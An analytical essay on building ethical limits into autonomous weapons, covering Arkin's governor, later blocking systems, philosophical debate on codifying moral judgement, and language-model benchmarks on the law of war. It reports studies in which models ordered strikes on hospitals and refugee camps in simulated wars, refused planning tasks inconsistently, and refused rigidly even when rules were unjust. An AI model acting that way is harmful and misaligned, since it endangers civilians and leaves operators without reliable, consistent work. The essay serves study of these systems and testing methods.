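In 2006 the US military found a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral in Afghanistan and decided not to bomb them. Arkin's team turned the case into a simulation. A drone flies along a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside marked kill zones. In one of these zones it comes across a group of fighters in a cemetery.

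The drone's ordinary software proposes an attack. The governor generates four relevant statements: the target is in the kill zone, the drone has identified it with enough certainty, it is a group of enemy soldiers, and it is near a cultural landmark. The orders oblige the drone to attack. But a rule drawn from the law protecting cultural property prohibits attacking any identified target close to a cultural landmark, and the programmers had classed the cemetery as one. The governor blocks the attack and reports the reason to the human commander.

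This matches what the American commanders did, though perhaps not why they did it. They may have been thinking of the mourners, or of the anger that bombing a funeral would cause. The governor's rule is only about location. It would have allowed an attack on the same men as they walked home through the kill zone. It would also have protected a mortar team firing from among the graves, although a site can lose its protection when fighters use it this way. A programmer could add a rule about funerals and an exception for mortars, but the software would then need a way to recognise a funeral. In the simulation it didn't have to recognise anything difficult, because the team supplied the map, the fighters and the landmark.

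### Choosing the weapon and the firing position

When the rules allow an attack, the governor still has to choose how to carry it out. The prototype starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It goes through the positions from which that weapon would work, rejects any where the blast would break a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and damage for the rest. It then selects the position from which an attack would do the least harm. If even that attack would do more harm than the target's importance justifies, it moves to a less effective weapon and searches again. If no weapon has an acceptable position, it doesn't fire.

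A table sets how much civilian harm is acceptable for a target, based on its importance from 1 to 5. A level 1 target justifies no civilian harm, a level 2 target justifies a low amount, and only a level 5 target justifies a high amount. The team made up these values for the demonstration.

In another test, a convoy with an importance rating of 2 has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor selects a 500-pound bomb, released so that it damages neither building. The people in the taxi may die, an outcome that a human commander might lawfully accept.

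But this test shows a weakness in the search, which stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable and so never checks whether a smaller one would have spared the taxi. The drone was also carrying missiles that, on the team's assumptions, endangered civilians within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. The bomb may still have been a defensible choice, because it had a 90% chance of success against such a convoy and the missile had only a 20% chance. Yet the law requires attackers to do what is feasible to reduce civilian harm, and software that stops at "acceptable" can miss a better option. The flaw would be easy to fix, and readers can find it because the team wrote the procedure down.

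### The "guilt" variable

The governor works from forecasts, and a second component, the ethical adaptor, is meant to limit the damage when they are wrong. It keeps a running score that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they say the robot doesn't feel anything. The score rises when an attack does more harm than the robot had forecast, or when operators criticise the robot's conduct. It never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. As the score passes a series of thresholds, the robot loses the use of its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum score it loses all of them until people have reviewed what happened, but it can still do reconnaissance.

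After each attack, the adaptor multiplies several kinds of harm by fixed weights, adds them up and scales the total by the importance of the mission. In the team's example, a robotic helicopter drops a guided bomb after forecasting no harm to civilians. Troops nearby then find two dead civilians, and the robot's sensors show a badly damaged building. Each civilian death counts for 1 point, underestimating the casualties by one step counts for 50, and underestimating the damage to buildings by one step counts for 25. The mission is of medium importance, so the scaling factor is 0.75:

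0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

This is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter then attacks a second target with missiles and kills more civilians than it forecast. The score reaches the maximum of 100, and the adaptor shuts down its remaining weapons.

The team acknowledges that it chose the weights arbitrarily, but the structure of the calculation matters too. The two deaths contribute only 1.5 of the 57.75 points. Nearly all the rest comes from the difference between forecast and result, so an attack that killed exactly the forecast number of civilians would add little or nothing. The scaling factor is also hard to defend. It drops to 0.5 on a mission of high importance, so the same unexpected deaths count for less, even though the calculation already uses the target's importance to decide how much harm is excessive.

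The adaptor is a strange model of guilt, because people also feel guilty about harm they foresaw. It makes more sense as a fault detector. If a robot's forecasts are badly wrong, its sensors or damage estimates are probably unreliable that day, which is a good reason to take away its largest weapons. But the adaptor acts only after people have died, and only if somebody counts them. In the example, troops on the ground found the bodies, but a drone far behind enemy lines would often have nobody to do that.

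### The responsibility advisor

Arkin's third component, the responsibility advisor, deals mainly with the people who send the robot out. Before a mission, it takes the operator through five steps. It first checks the operator's identity and training. The operator then chooses a mission that a superior has approved. Next, the advisor presents each obligation to attack in plain language, with related cases from the news, and the operator has to accept each one separately. It does the same for any prohibition that has changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

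The advisor also controls overrides. One operator can stop an attack immediately. It takes two authorised people to make the robot fire when the governor has blocked it, and they must first see which rules they would be breaking. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wiser to leave out the override that allows firing, so that the system can only err by not firing.

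Many people seem to share that instinct. In an online survey that Arkin's laboratory ran for the same project, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, and 66% wanted robots held to higher ethical standards than soldiers. The typical respondent was a young, educated man who liked technology, so the figures don't represent the public.

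In the team's only reported test of the advisor, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the right obligations and prohibitions appeared on the screen. The test didn't measure whether operators read them. A tired operator on a tenth mission may click through the list without taking it in, as people often do with software terms. It is also unclear whether typing a name is enough to make that operator fairly responsible.

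### Matthias's critique

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that the idea of a governor is misleading. Watt's device worked partly because the owner of a steam engine wanted it to, since an engine running out of control would wreck his own mill. Matthias argues that Arkin's version involves a clash of interests that the original didn't have. The army that runs the robot also controls the governor, and it may want exactly the shot that the governor blocks. He concludes that this makes effective control impossible in the form Arkin proposes.

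"Impossible" is too strong, because armies already restrain themselves in ways that make them give up some targets, for example by letting lawyers object to planned strikes. The two-person override and the automatic report to lawyers would help an army that wants such restraint, but a government could delete them, as it could any restriction in software.

Matthias also objects that the governor runs together laws, the principles of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules. This objection is harder to answer, because every obligation in the system comes from the rules of engagement, which a commander can rewrite before each mission. Yet Arkin's team describes whatever passes the test as "ethical". Shooting the half-dressed man whom Orwell refused to shoot would pass easily if the orders said to attack enemy soldiers. Arkin and colleagues reply that the law of war already contains much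 compassion, since it protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, so a robot that obeyed it strictly would be acting compassionately. This is a good answer for the wounded, but it doesn't help Orwell's man, whom the law leaves unprotected.

Matthias also objects that morality includes conscience and dissent, not just correcting deviations from a reference action as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room. The governor can't conclude, as a soldier can, that the reference action itself is wrong. Arkin can accept this objection because he claims only that robots could meet a standard of conduct. The objection matters much more to anyone who thinks a weapon should also act for the right reasons.

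His last worry is that engineers who write these rules settle moral questions in code, away from public scrutiny and democratic control. One example is the table that sets how much civilian harm a target justifies. But commanders make the same judgement in private today, usually without writing down a general standard, and outsiders could at least inspect a table. The worry is really about secrecy, and an army could address it by publishing the rules, or at least those that an enemy couldn't exploit.

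### Systems that only block attacks

Some later designers concluded that Arkin was trying to do too much. In 2018 the Australian researchers Galliott and Scholz proposed a much smaller system called "minimally-just" AI, or MinAI. It would recognise protected sites, people signalling surrender, and anything marked with a protected symbol such as the red cross, and would prevent attacks on them. It would have no obligations to attack, no guilt score and no calculation of what a target is worth. It could even go into an ordinary guided missile that a person has aimed. Galliott and Scholz argue that fear of speculative AI has distracted people from making existing weapons comply better with the law.

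A system that can only cancel attacks is appealing because it cannot start a wrongful one. Suppose an army plans 1,000 strikes, and 20 of them would hit something protected. If the system recognises 80% of protected people and objects, it prevents 16 of the 20 mistakes. If it also gives false alarms in 5% of the other 980 cases, it cancels 49 lawful attacks. Many commanders would accept that trade-off, although cancelling an attack on a rocket launcher can also lead to deaths.

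The calculation assumes that planners are as careful as before. If they rely on the system and check less, so that 100 of their 1,000 strikes would hit something protected, the system lets 20 of those through, and the army hits the same number of protected targets as before it had the system. This is a realistic danger. In the Minab case, some staff reportedly expected the targeting software to flag outdated intelligence, and it didn't.

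Galliott and Scholz discuss two other objections. An enemy may fool the image recognition, or may commit perfidy, which means pretending to be protected to gain an advantage, for instance by painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. They conclude that the moral case for MinAI survives both. This seems right as long as the system can only block attacks. Soldiers face false surrenders too, and the law punishes the deception rather than allowing soldiers to ignore white flags.

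Australia has tried to put the idea into practice. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes Athena AI, a system that a small company of the same name developed with government funding. The system uses Galliott and Scholz's proposal as its ethical foundation. Its image classifier looks for signs of surrender, signs of injury, non-combatants and protected symbols. When it finds one, it alerts an operator that the person or object is off limits. Athena AI is a decision-support system that doesn't block attacks itself, and a human remains legally and morally responsible for each one.

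During development, a former military lawyer wrote scenarios involving difficult decisions on limited intelligence. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors specialists worked through them with the engineers and produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The developers can trace each neural network back to its training data, and operators can see the system's confidence in each classification. However, the article gives no figures on how often the classifier is right, and Roberson's co-authors include people from the company and from the research centre that backed the project. The article is good evidence that a company can take ethics seriously during design, but not that fewer civilians will die as a result.

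The same software can also make attacks easier. In marketing material, Athena AI (2023) offers decision support for "joint fires", or coordinated strikes by different parts of a military. Transcend Media Service's *Australia Ignoring Moral Red Lines with Unregulated AI Warfare* reports that an American company has since bought the firm, and discusses Athena as part of the trend it describes as most alarming, the spread of AI targeting software. The two descriptions are compatible, because a program that quickly identifies the people an operator may not attack also lets him attack the others sooner.

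### Enforcing rules while a system runs

Software engineers have developed more flexible ways of doing what the governor does. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes an "enforcer" that can be added to an existing robot. The enforcer monitors what is happening, compares it with a set of ethical rules and steers the robot's behaviour to fit them. People can add, remove or change rules without rebuilding the robot. The team tested the enforcer with nine rules on a care robot for people with diabetes, both in simulation and on a real machine. It kept the robot within the rules and slowed it negligibly.

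Each rule has a default and a series of exceptions. For example, if a patient is not exercising, the robot by default waits a minute and shows the next exercise. But if the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them. If it has already encouraged them, it asks how they are. If they have a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one in the list.

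Real rules usually have exceptions, and exceptions to those, so this captures ordinary moral reasoning better than Arkin's flat list of prohibitions. But copying it directly into a weapon would be risky. Suppose a drone is told to attack armoured vehicles unless someone is surrendering. An officer then adds a further exception, telling it to attack anyway if an enemy general is on board. If the general is the one surrendering, the drone kills him. Arkin's governor would hold fire, because a single prohibition is enough to block the attack whatever else is true. Being able to change rules easily is also less welcome in a weapon than in a hospital, because the people who most want to change them may be the ones the rules are meant to restrain.

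Another proposal from 2026 concerns who writes the rules. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that when an organisation writes the controls on its own AI system, those controls may determine what the system can reach but not the authority under which it acts. They want every AI agent, which for them includes autonomous weapons, to be registered and tied to an identified legal person. Machine-readable legal instruments would then govern each act as it happens, and in the military version the mission plan would be one of these instruments. This partly answers Matthias, because the army would no longer be the only author of its weapons' limits. But the proposal still needs a state willing to bind its own forces, and it has not been tested empirically.

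### The dependence on correct perception

All of these designs apply rules to descriptions of the world, and the descriptions can be false. A perfect rule against attacking people who surrender protects only those whose surrender the software recognises. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge this, but they assume that a robot will be able to identify its targets accurately and estimate how certain each identification is, which they describe as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Image recognition has improved greatly since then, and cheap drones can now pick out vehicles. Telling a wounded man from one who is taking cover is much harder, and Moor regards computers' lack of common sense as probably the most serious objection to ethical robots of any kind.

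Missing information is a particular danger because the governor permits an attack when it finds that no prohibition applies. It will not apply a prohibition against hitting schools if the school is missing from its data. Even an excellent rule about schools would therefore not have helped at Minab, where the database still listed the site as military.

Defenders can fairly reply that people also act on false descriptions, and that Arkin's standard was always a comparison with people. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, a 2024 essay, also objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. A drone might recognise tanks almost perfectly in open desert and do badly in a snowy village, so a critic who calls it unreliable needs to say where. This reply also supports the case for narrowing the weapon's job, because an army can trust the rules most where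 it knows the sensors work.

Designers could also reverse the burden of proof. The weapon would attack only if recent images showed that nothing protected was there, rather than attacking unless the data showed something protected. This would probably have saved the school. But it would also stop the weapon from firing in many of the places where armies most want to use it, such as towns full of buildings that cameras cannot see into.

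## Whether moral judgement in war can be put into rules or learned

Even a weapon with perfect sensors would need rules to apply to what it detected, and some philosophers doubt that anyone could write adequate ones. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, built an objection to autonomous weapons on this doubt. They wanted an objection that better technology could never answer, and it runs roughly like this:

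1. Moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, however long.
2. A machine can only follow such a list.
3. So no machine can make moral judgements.

This is the anti-codifiability argument, since to codify a judgement is to write it out as rules. (The same paper also argues that machines cannot act for the right reasons, which is a separate objection.)

Purves and colleagues don't argue for an absolute ban, because they accept that their objection could be outweighed if machines were sufficiently better at choosing the right targets. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a philosophical commentary on their paper, compares a hypothetical soldier and machine. The soldier has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20% of the time, because he is slow and misreads what he sees. The machine has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target 5% of the time. Most people living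 near the fighting would prefer the machine.

### Whether anyone could write the rules

The philosopher John McDowell gave the best-known defence of the first premise in 1979. He argued that however carefully someone draws up a moral code, applying it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Jonathan Dancy goes further. He thinks moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles at all, because the same fact can count for an act in one situation and against it in another. If a man is running away from a patrol, that is usually a reason not to shoot him, but it is a reason to shoot him if he is running to a machine gun. Even philosophers who believe in general principles mostly concede that people need judgement to apply them.

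An engineer can fix a rule that fails in any single case by adding an exception, but McDowell argues that the exceptions never end. This problem matters less for a weapon with a narrow task, such as a ship's gun that fires only at missiles.

MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that law and morality already resemble automatic systems in their structure and that people who value the rule of law should want machines to apply it. This has some appeal, because a wounded man's survival shouldn't depend on which soldier finds him. But the law of war contains words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them.

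### Recognising surrender

Under the rule on surrender, nobody may attack a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, provided he commits no hostile act and doesn't try to escape. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that this rule is very hard for a machine to apply, because the weapon has to recognise an intention that people express in many ways. A tank crew typically turns the turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag. Aircraft have no widely agreed way to surrender. Infantry may drop their rifles and raise their hands, but a frightened soldier may also wave a shirt or lie face down, and an attacker who understands him must spare him.

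A list of surrender gestures can also protect too many people. Soldiers could raise their hands whenever a drone appeared and pick up their rifles when it left. That is perfidy, a war crime, but the drone would have to tell a false surrender from a real one. Sparrow adds that a drone cannot take prisoners. If a soldier surrenders to it sincerely and nobody comes to collect him, he may be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time, though from the air he would look much like a soldier who had faked surrender.

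Sparrow doesn't think the problem is insoluble in principle, since people solve it, but he expected it to remain difficult for perhaps several decades. Part of the difficulty he described was that computers were bad at recognising objects from a moving vehicle, and they have since improved a great deal. Soldiers in Ukraine have also surrendered to remotely piloted drones whose pilots understood them through the camera, so the image must sometimes contain enough information. Interpreting the image is harder than capturing it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) addresses the complaint that autonomous weapons miss such subtle cues, and defends modern systems as a step towards less brutal warfare despite "their very real limitations".

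How reliably the weapon must recognise surrender depends again on what it is compared with. Someone who cares only about reducing deaths should accept a weapon that does this as well as soldiers actually do. But if a surrendering soldier has a right not to be attacked, it seems odd that the enemy owes that soldier less care because it sent a robot. People who hold this view may require the weapon to do as well as a conscientious soldier, or even to be nearly perfect. Sparrow leaves open which standard to use.

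An army can also try to avoid the problem. It could build weapons that attack only troops who are firing, but the enemy could legally stop firing until the weapon left. It could propose that all forces carry electronic surrender beacons. These might work for ships and tanks, but few militias would carry them, and a soldier who lost his beacon could not surrender. Sparrow thinks the most promising option is to use autonomous weapons only in kinds of warfare where surrender is rare or where it is easy to recognise, such as war at sea.

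The time between launch and impact also matters. A torpedo may run for half an hour. If the ship surrenders in that time, its sinking is a tragedy but not a crime, because an officer could check for surrender before firing. Sparrow contrasts this with a weapon on a "long leash", which searches for targets across a wide area for a long period. Nobody has checked whether the people it finds have surrendered, so the weapon has to make that judgement itself.

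### A child with a rifle

Suppose a drone's camera shows a boy of about ten with a rifle, on a path near the front line. A child who takes a direct part in the fighting loses his legal protection while he does so, as an adult would, although the people who recruited him may be war criminals. The boy's age therefore doesn't settle his legal status, and neither does the rifle, since he may be guarding goats, carrying home something he found, or waiting to ambush a patrol.

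"Never attack a child" is a clear rule and would probably save lives, but it would leave soldiers undefended if a child took aim at them, and it would give armed groups another reason to recruit children. "Attack anyone who takes part in the fighting" would permit killings that most soldiers would refuse to carry out. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes one such case in *Army of None* (2018). In Afghanistan, a girl of five or six walked around his sniper team with some goats and, as he later realised, reported their position by radio. Scharre believes the law would have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it.

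An engineer might try a better rule, which permits attacking a child only if he is about to kill someone and nothing less will stop him. This rule is correct, and an officer could teach it to recruits, but it leaves nearly all of the judgement to whoever applies it. The drone would have to work out what the child is about to do and whether a warning shot would scare him off. I think this is the most convincing version of the first premise, because it doesn't depend on finding a gap in the rules.

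### Proportionality when the numbers are uncertain

Now suppose a commander is considering a strike on a rocket launcher beside a block of flats. Analysts think there is an 80% chance that the strike would kill two civilians and a 20% chance that it would kill forty, because families may be sheltering in the basement. The average is:

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6

Another launcher stands beside a workshop, where a strike would almost certainly kill ten people. A program that compared the average number of deaths would treat the two strikes as nearly the same, but a careful commander might not, because the first has a one-in-five chance of killing many people and an hour of watching that building might show whether anyone is in the basement. If the launcher there isn't about to fire, the duty to take precautions is a reason to wait.

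Even if everyone agreed on a figure of ten deaths, the commander would still have to decide whether ten is excessive. *Out of the loop*, a legal analysis of autonomous weapons, describes the law of war as a balance between military necessity and humanity, but the two sides have no common unit. Civilian harm consists of deaths, injuries and ruined homes, while military advantage consists of things like launchers destroyed, ground held or a brigade delayed by half a day. A commander could try to convert the advantage into lives saved, but he would have to guess where the launcher would have fired next. He would also have to decide whether his own soldiers' lives count for as much as those of civilians on the other side, which lawyers dispute. Almost everyone would say that two hundred civilian deaths are excessive for killing one sentry, but people disagree about less extreme cases.

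Lawyers handle this by asking how a reasonable person would decide. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia examined NATO's bombing of that country. It thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh civilian harm and military advantage differently, and that commanders would disagree among themselves in close cases. It proposed using the values of the "reasonable military commander". In the Galić case in 2003, the tribunal's judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test concerns what the attacker knew or should have found out, so a strike that kills forty people after a diligent check may still have been lawful.

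Two reasonable commanders can reach different decisions under this standard without either breaking the law, so a close case has no single correct answer for a machine to compute. Armies do set thresholds for expected civilian deaths, but partly to settle who must approve a strike, and a strike below the threshold could still be unlawful. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for urban strikes was reportedly 35.

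A programmer can avoid the close cases by setting a much stricter limit, such as forbidding any attack that is expected to kill a civilian. The weapon would then not have to weigh civilian lives against the military value of a target, but it would still have to estimate whether civilians are present. The rule would also forbid many attacks that the law permits.

### What learning changes

The hard cases give the first premise considerable support, at least for fighting near civilians. The second premise, that machines can only follow a list of rules, now looks much weaker. Purves and colleagues relied partly on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that a computer following separate instructions could never reproduce the tacit knowledge behind human decisions. *Should We Stop Killer Robots* objected at the time that a machine could derive its own principles from many examples.

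Roughly speaking, developers make large language models by training a network on an enormous amount of text and then adjusting it according to ratings of its answers. They may write down principles to guide the adjustment, but the finished model doesn't look up its moral judgements in a list. What it has learned is spread across billions of numbers that nobody wrote as moral rules or can simply read as such.

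A defender of the argument could reply that a network is still a program, because the computer only multiplies and adds as instructed. This is true, but it changes what "rules" means. McDowell claimed that nobody could write out moral judgement as a code and get the right answer in every case by applying it mechanically. He didn't show that no calculation could produce the same verdicts as a good person. So if "rules" means moral principles, the second premise is false of learned systems. If it means instructions of any kind, the second premise is true, but McDowell's claim no longer supports the first. Either way, the argument fails as Purves and colleagues stated it.

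Learned systems may still judge badly. Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether a machine could, in principle, make the judgements that Aristotle expected of a *phronimos*, a person of practical wisdom, and use autonomous weapons as an example. Learning also has drawbacks that coded rules don't. People can find the flaw that endangers the taxi by reading the procedure for Arkin's governor, but they can't find flaws in a large network just by reading it. And if commanders disagree about proportionality, a model trained on their decisions will learn a mixture of their views, or the views of whoever chose the examples.

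### Knowing the law and choosing lawful targets

Most small drones use image-recognition software, not language models. But militaries are adopting language models for planning, and researchers have begun to test the models' decisions against the laws of war.

The simplest test is an exam. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions based on American military documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and professional ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 did best, at 95.4%, and the weakest model scored 81.1%. Each question has three options, so guessing would give about 33%.

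These scores mostly measure whether a model can recall the rules. One question describes an attack that would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a "significant" military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm isn't excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

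Drinkall tested what models do when they have to choose targets themselves. In each simulation, one model played six invented countries in an air war lasting 14 turns. On each turn, every country chose up to three actions from a list of 30. Fifteen of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which may or may not be lawful to attack. Three models each played 30 simulations.

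| Model | Simulations with a strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

GPT-4o, which got 95% of the exam questions right, ordered an attack on a civilian target in about a third of its simulations. The list named the targets, so a failure to recognise them cannot explain this. The model had evidently learned the rule against attacking civilians, but still chose actions that broke it.

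The percentages make civilian strikes sound more frequent than they were. Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns would take 252 actions, so even Llama's civilian strikes were only about one action in 73. That is still a terrible rate for bombing hospitals and refugee camps. The list of options may also have encouraged violence, as Drinkall acknowledges, since half of them were strikes. The results show that these models could choose plainly unlawful targets, but not that they would do so more often than officers in the same game, because no human players took the same test.

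Newer models have done better on a different test, though not well enough to use weapons unsupervised. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned real conflicts since 1945 into 136 anonymised scenarios and asked nine models to plan an operation in each. Three of the nine, including the two that scored highest, then marked all the plans, including their own, against checklists written by experts in military law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law at 92.0% of the points where it could have broken it, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and often approved attacks on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected. Developers have since released stronger models.

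Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. Li and colleagues found that models which named the relevant legal limits more often also complied more often, and concluded that most violations came from failing to notice a limit. This is plausible, but the same correlation would appear if better models were simply better at both. The conclusion also doesn't explain the civilian strikes in the earlier simulations, where the targets were obviously civilian.

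The marking method also bears on the first premise. The experts turned proportionality into a checklist, so a high score means a model agreed with how they codified it. When models marked a sample of 27 scenarios with the checklists, they matched human experts 88.9% of the time on average, compared with 71.1% when they used their own legal judgement. Written rules evidently help, even with learned systems. But these experts could write their rules at a desk, with past cases to draw on, which is much easier than anticipating every situation a drone may meet.

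### Consistency under pressure and rewording

A model that usually gives the right verdict may still change it for bad reasons. In the air-war simulations, the average expected death toll of a strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Some of that increase could be a response to a worsening war, in which a bridge or a port may matter more. But strikes on purely civilian targets, which are prohibited at every stage of a war, also became more frequent.

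Drinkall also changed the region named in the scenario and kept everything else the same. This made no detectable difference to the number of civilian strikes, but Gemini 2.5 ordered 82% more dual-use strikes when the war was in the Middle East than when it was in the South China Sea. The result shows that changing a single place name can change how a model fights. It isn't clear evidence of prejudice, because a model might reasonably assume that a war on land involves more railways, and ten simulations per region is a small sample.

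The models' refusals were inconsistent too. In tests by Li and colleagues, all three leading commercial models refused to plan operations in scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario from the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. A higher refusal rate also didn't mean closer compliance with the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 only 8.1%, yet Claude complied with the law more often when it answered.

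Missing and contradictory information caused the most worrying changes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tactical quality of Claude's plans fell from 0.84 to 0.52 when the researchers removed 60% of the scenario, and to 0.48 when they replaced 40% of the details with conflicting reports. These scores don't measure legality, but the plans got worse in ways that matter for it, especially when a commander doesn't know whether families are in the basement. When information about nearby civilians was missing but troop numbers remained, models tended to plan around the troop numbers instead of becoming more cautious. Given conflicting reports, they often picked one and ignored the rest.

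Engineers often compress language models to fit small computers, and might have to do so for a weapon that carried its own model. Heavy compression reduced the legal compliance of one small model, Llama 3.2, from 31.0% to 7.5%, and the compressed model still took 17 seconds on average to reach a decision. A good score in a data centre is therefore weak evidence that a compressed version would perform well on a drone.

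### Correct verdicts and understanding

Someone who understands the rule on surrender knows why it exists, can apply it to a gesture nobody has listed, and can tell when it no longer applies. Researchers could test a model for some of this by varying a scenario. If a surrendering man waves a blue cloth instead of a white one, the model's verdict should stay the same, and if he reaches for a grenade, it should change. None of these experiments varies its cases systematically, so a high score could reflect understanding or just familiarity with similar cases.

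Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points in the five models that Li and colleagues tested this way, because the models were more likely to check whether a target was protected before recommending a strike. Such written reasoning is some evidence of understanding, though a model can also learn to write the expected legal phrases without understanding them. The difference between understanding and learned patterns matters for the standard of conduct mainly because a system that has only learned patterns is more likely to fail in a situation unlike its training.

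Models can also stick to rules too rigidly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help people evade rules even when the rules are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. If a model can't tell when a rule has lost its authority, it lacks part of what McDowell and Dancy meant by judgement, even though nobody gave it a list of rules. This habit would be reassuring in a weapon following a rule that protected civilians, but dangerous if the weapon were given an unlawful order.

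## Testing a weapon's ethical behaviour

Experiments with language models show how software might choose targets in a game, but an army deciding whether to field a particular drone needs evidence about that drone. Engineers already test whether weapons fly straight and hit their targets. The most ambitious attempt to add ethics to those tests is ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values), a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military. The name honours the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots had to obey a law against harming people.

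### DARPA's ASIMOV programme

DARPA's ASIMOV programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act well in it. It needs both measurements because a drone that has never hit a civilian may only have flown over empty desert. The call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), compares the idea to "technology readiness levels", a scale from the 1970s for how close an invention is to practical use. A weapon might one day have an "autonomy readiness level" for each of several ethical principles. DARPA chose autonomous weapons as the test case because it considers them the most demanding. The programme does not build weapons or write software for them.

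In December 2024 DARPA (2024) named seven contractors: CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, the research arm of RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales in Australia. The known contracts are small for the Pentagon. Kitware (2024) announced one worth $3.9 million, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* reported one worth $8 million for CoVar. The contractors are trying different methods. Kitware breaks ethical principles down into behaviour that a simulator can record, while CoVar, according to its partner Duality AI (2025), is developing a "mathematics of ethics" that uses knowledge graphs, or networks of linked facts.

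DARPA defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards or qualities that military personnel consider important and that guide their decisions during operations. This definition covers whatever soldiers value, whether or not they should value it, so an army with bad values could use it to rate a brutal weapon highly. DARPA reduces this danger by tying the values to international humanitarian law and the rules of engagement. It also makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the programme, but this helps protect civilians only if the commander intends to spare them.

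When DARPA announced the contracts, the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible." He also called the work "wildly aspirational".

ASIMOV has two 12-month phases, the second optional, so contracts from late 2024 would expire around the end of 2026. DARPA does not appear to have published a final report or announced an outcome. In January 2026 its programme page, *ASIMOV*, still described the benchmarks as to come. The most detailed public result so far is REBAR, a benchmark that Kitware's team released in May 2026.

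### How REBAR turns principles into scores

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI:

- **Responsible:** people use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI.
- **Equitable:** organisations take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and outsiders can audit its methods and data.
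- **Reliable:** the system has well-defined uses, and its makers test that it is safe and effective in them.
- **Governable:** the system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off if it misbehaves.

None of these mentions civilians, and several are about organisations more than machines. Flying a drone through a simulation cannot show whether its developers kept honest records. The testers therefore supply much of the moral content at the next stage, when they decide which behaviour counts.

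The team divides the five principles into 43 "key attributes", such as classifying bystanders correctly. It divides the attributes into 121 kinds of behaviour, and the behaviours into 135 "observables", which a computer can read from the record of a simulated flight. One observable might be whether the drone detected a particular vehicle. The same observable can count towards several principles.

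To run a test, a user describes the mission and the scene in ordinary English. A tool that uses a language model turns the description into a precise specification, and other software generates variations of it, for example by moving vehicles, thickening the fog or adding bystanders. The drone's control software then flies the mission in each variation in a realistic simulator.

Every observable has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the scene and not on how the drone performs. In the team's example, the difficulty of spotting vehicles depends on the hours until noon, the rain, the fog and the drone's altitude. Suppose the drone is at 3,000 metres, five hours before noon, in level 2 fog and level 1 rain. The rain has the lowest difficulty rating of the four conditions, 20, so the observable's difficulty is also 20.

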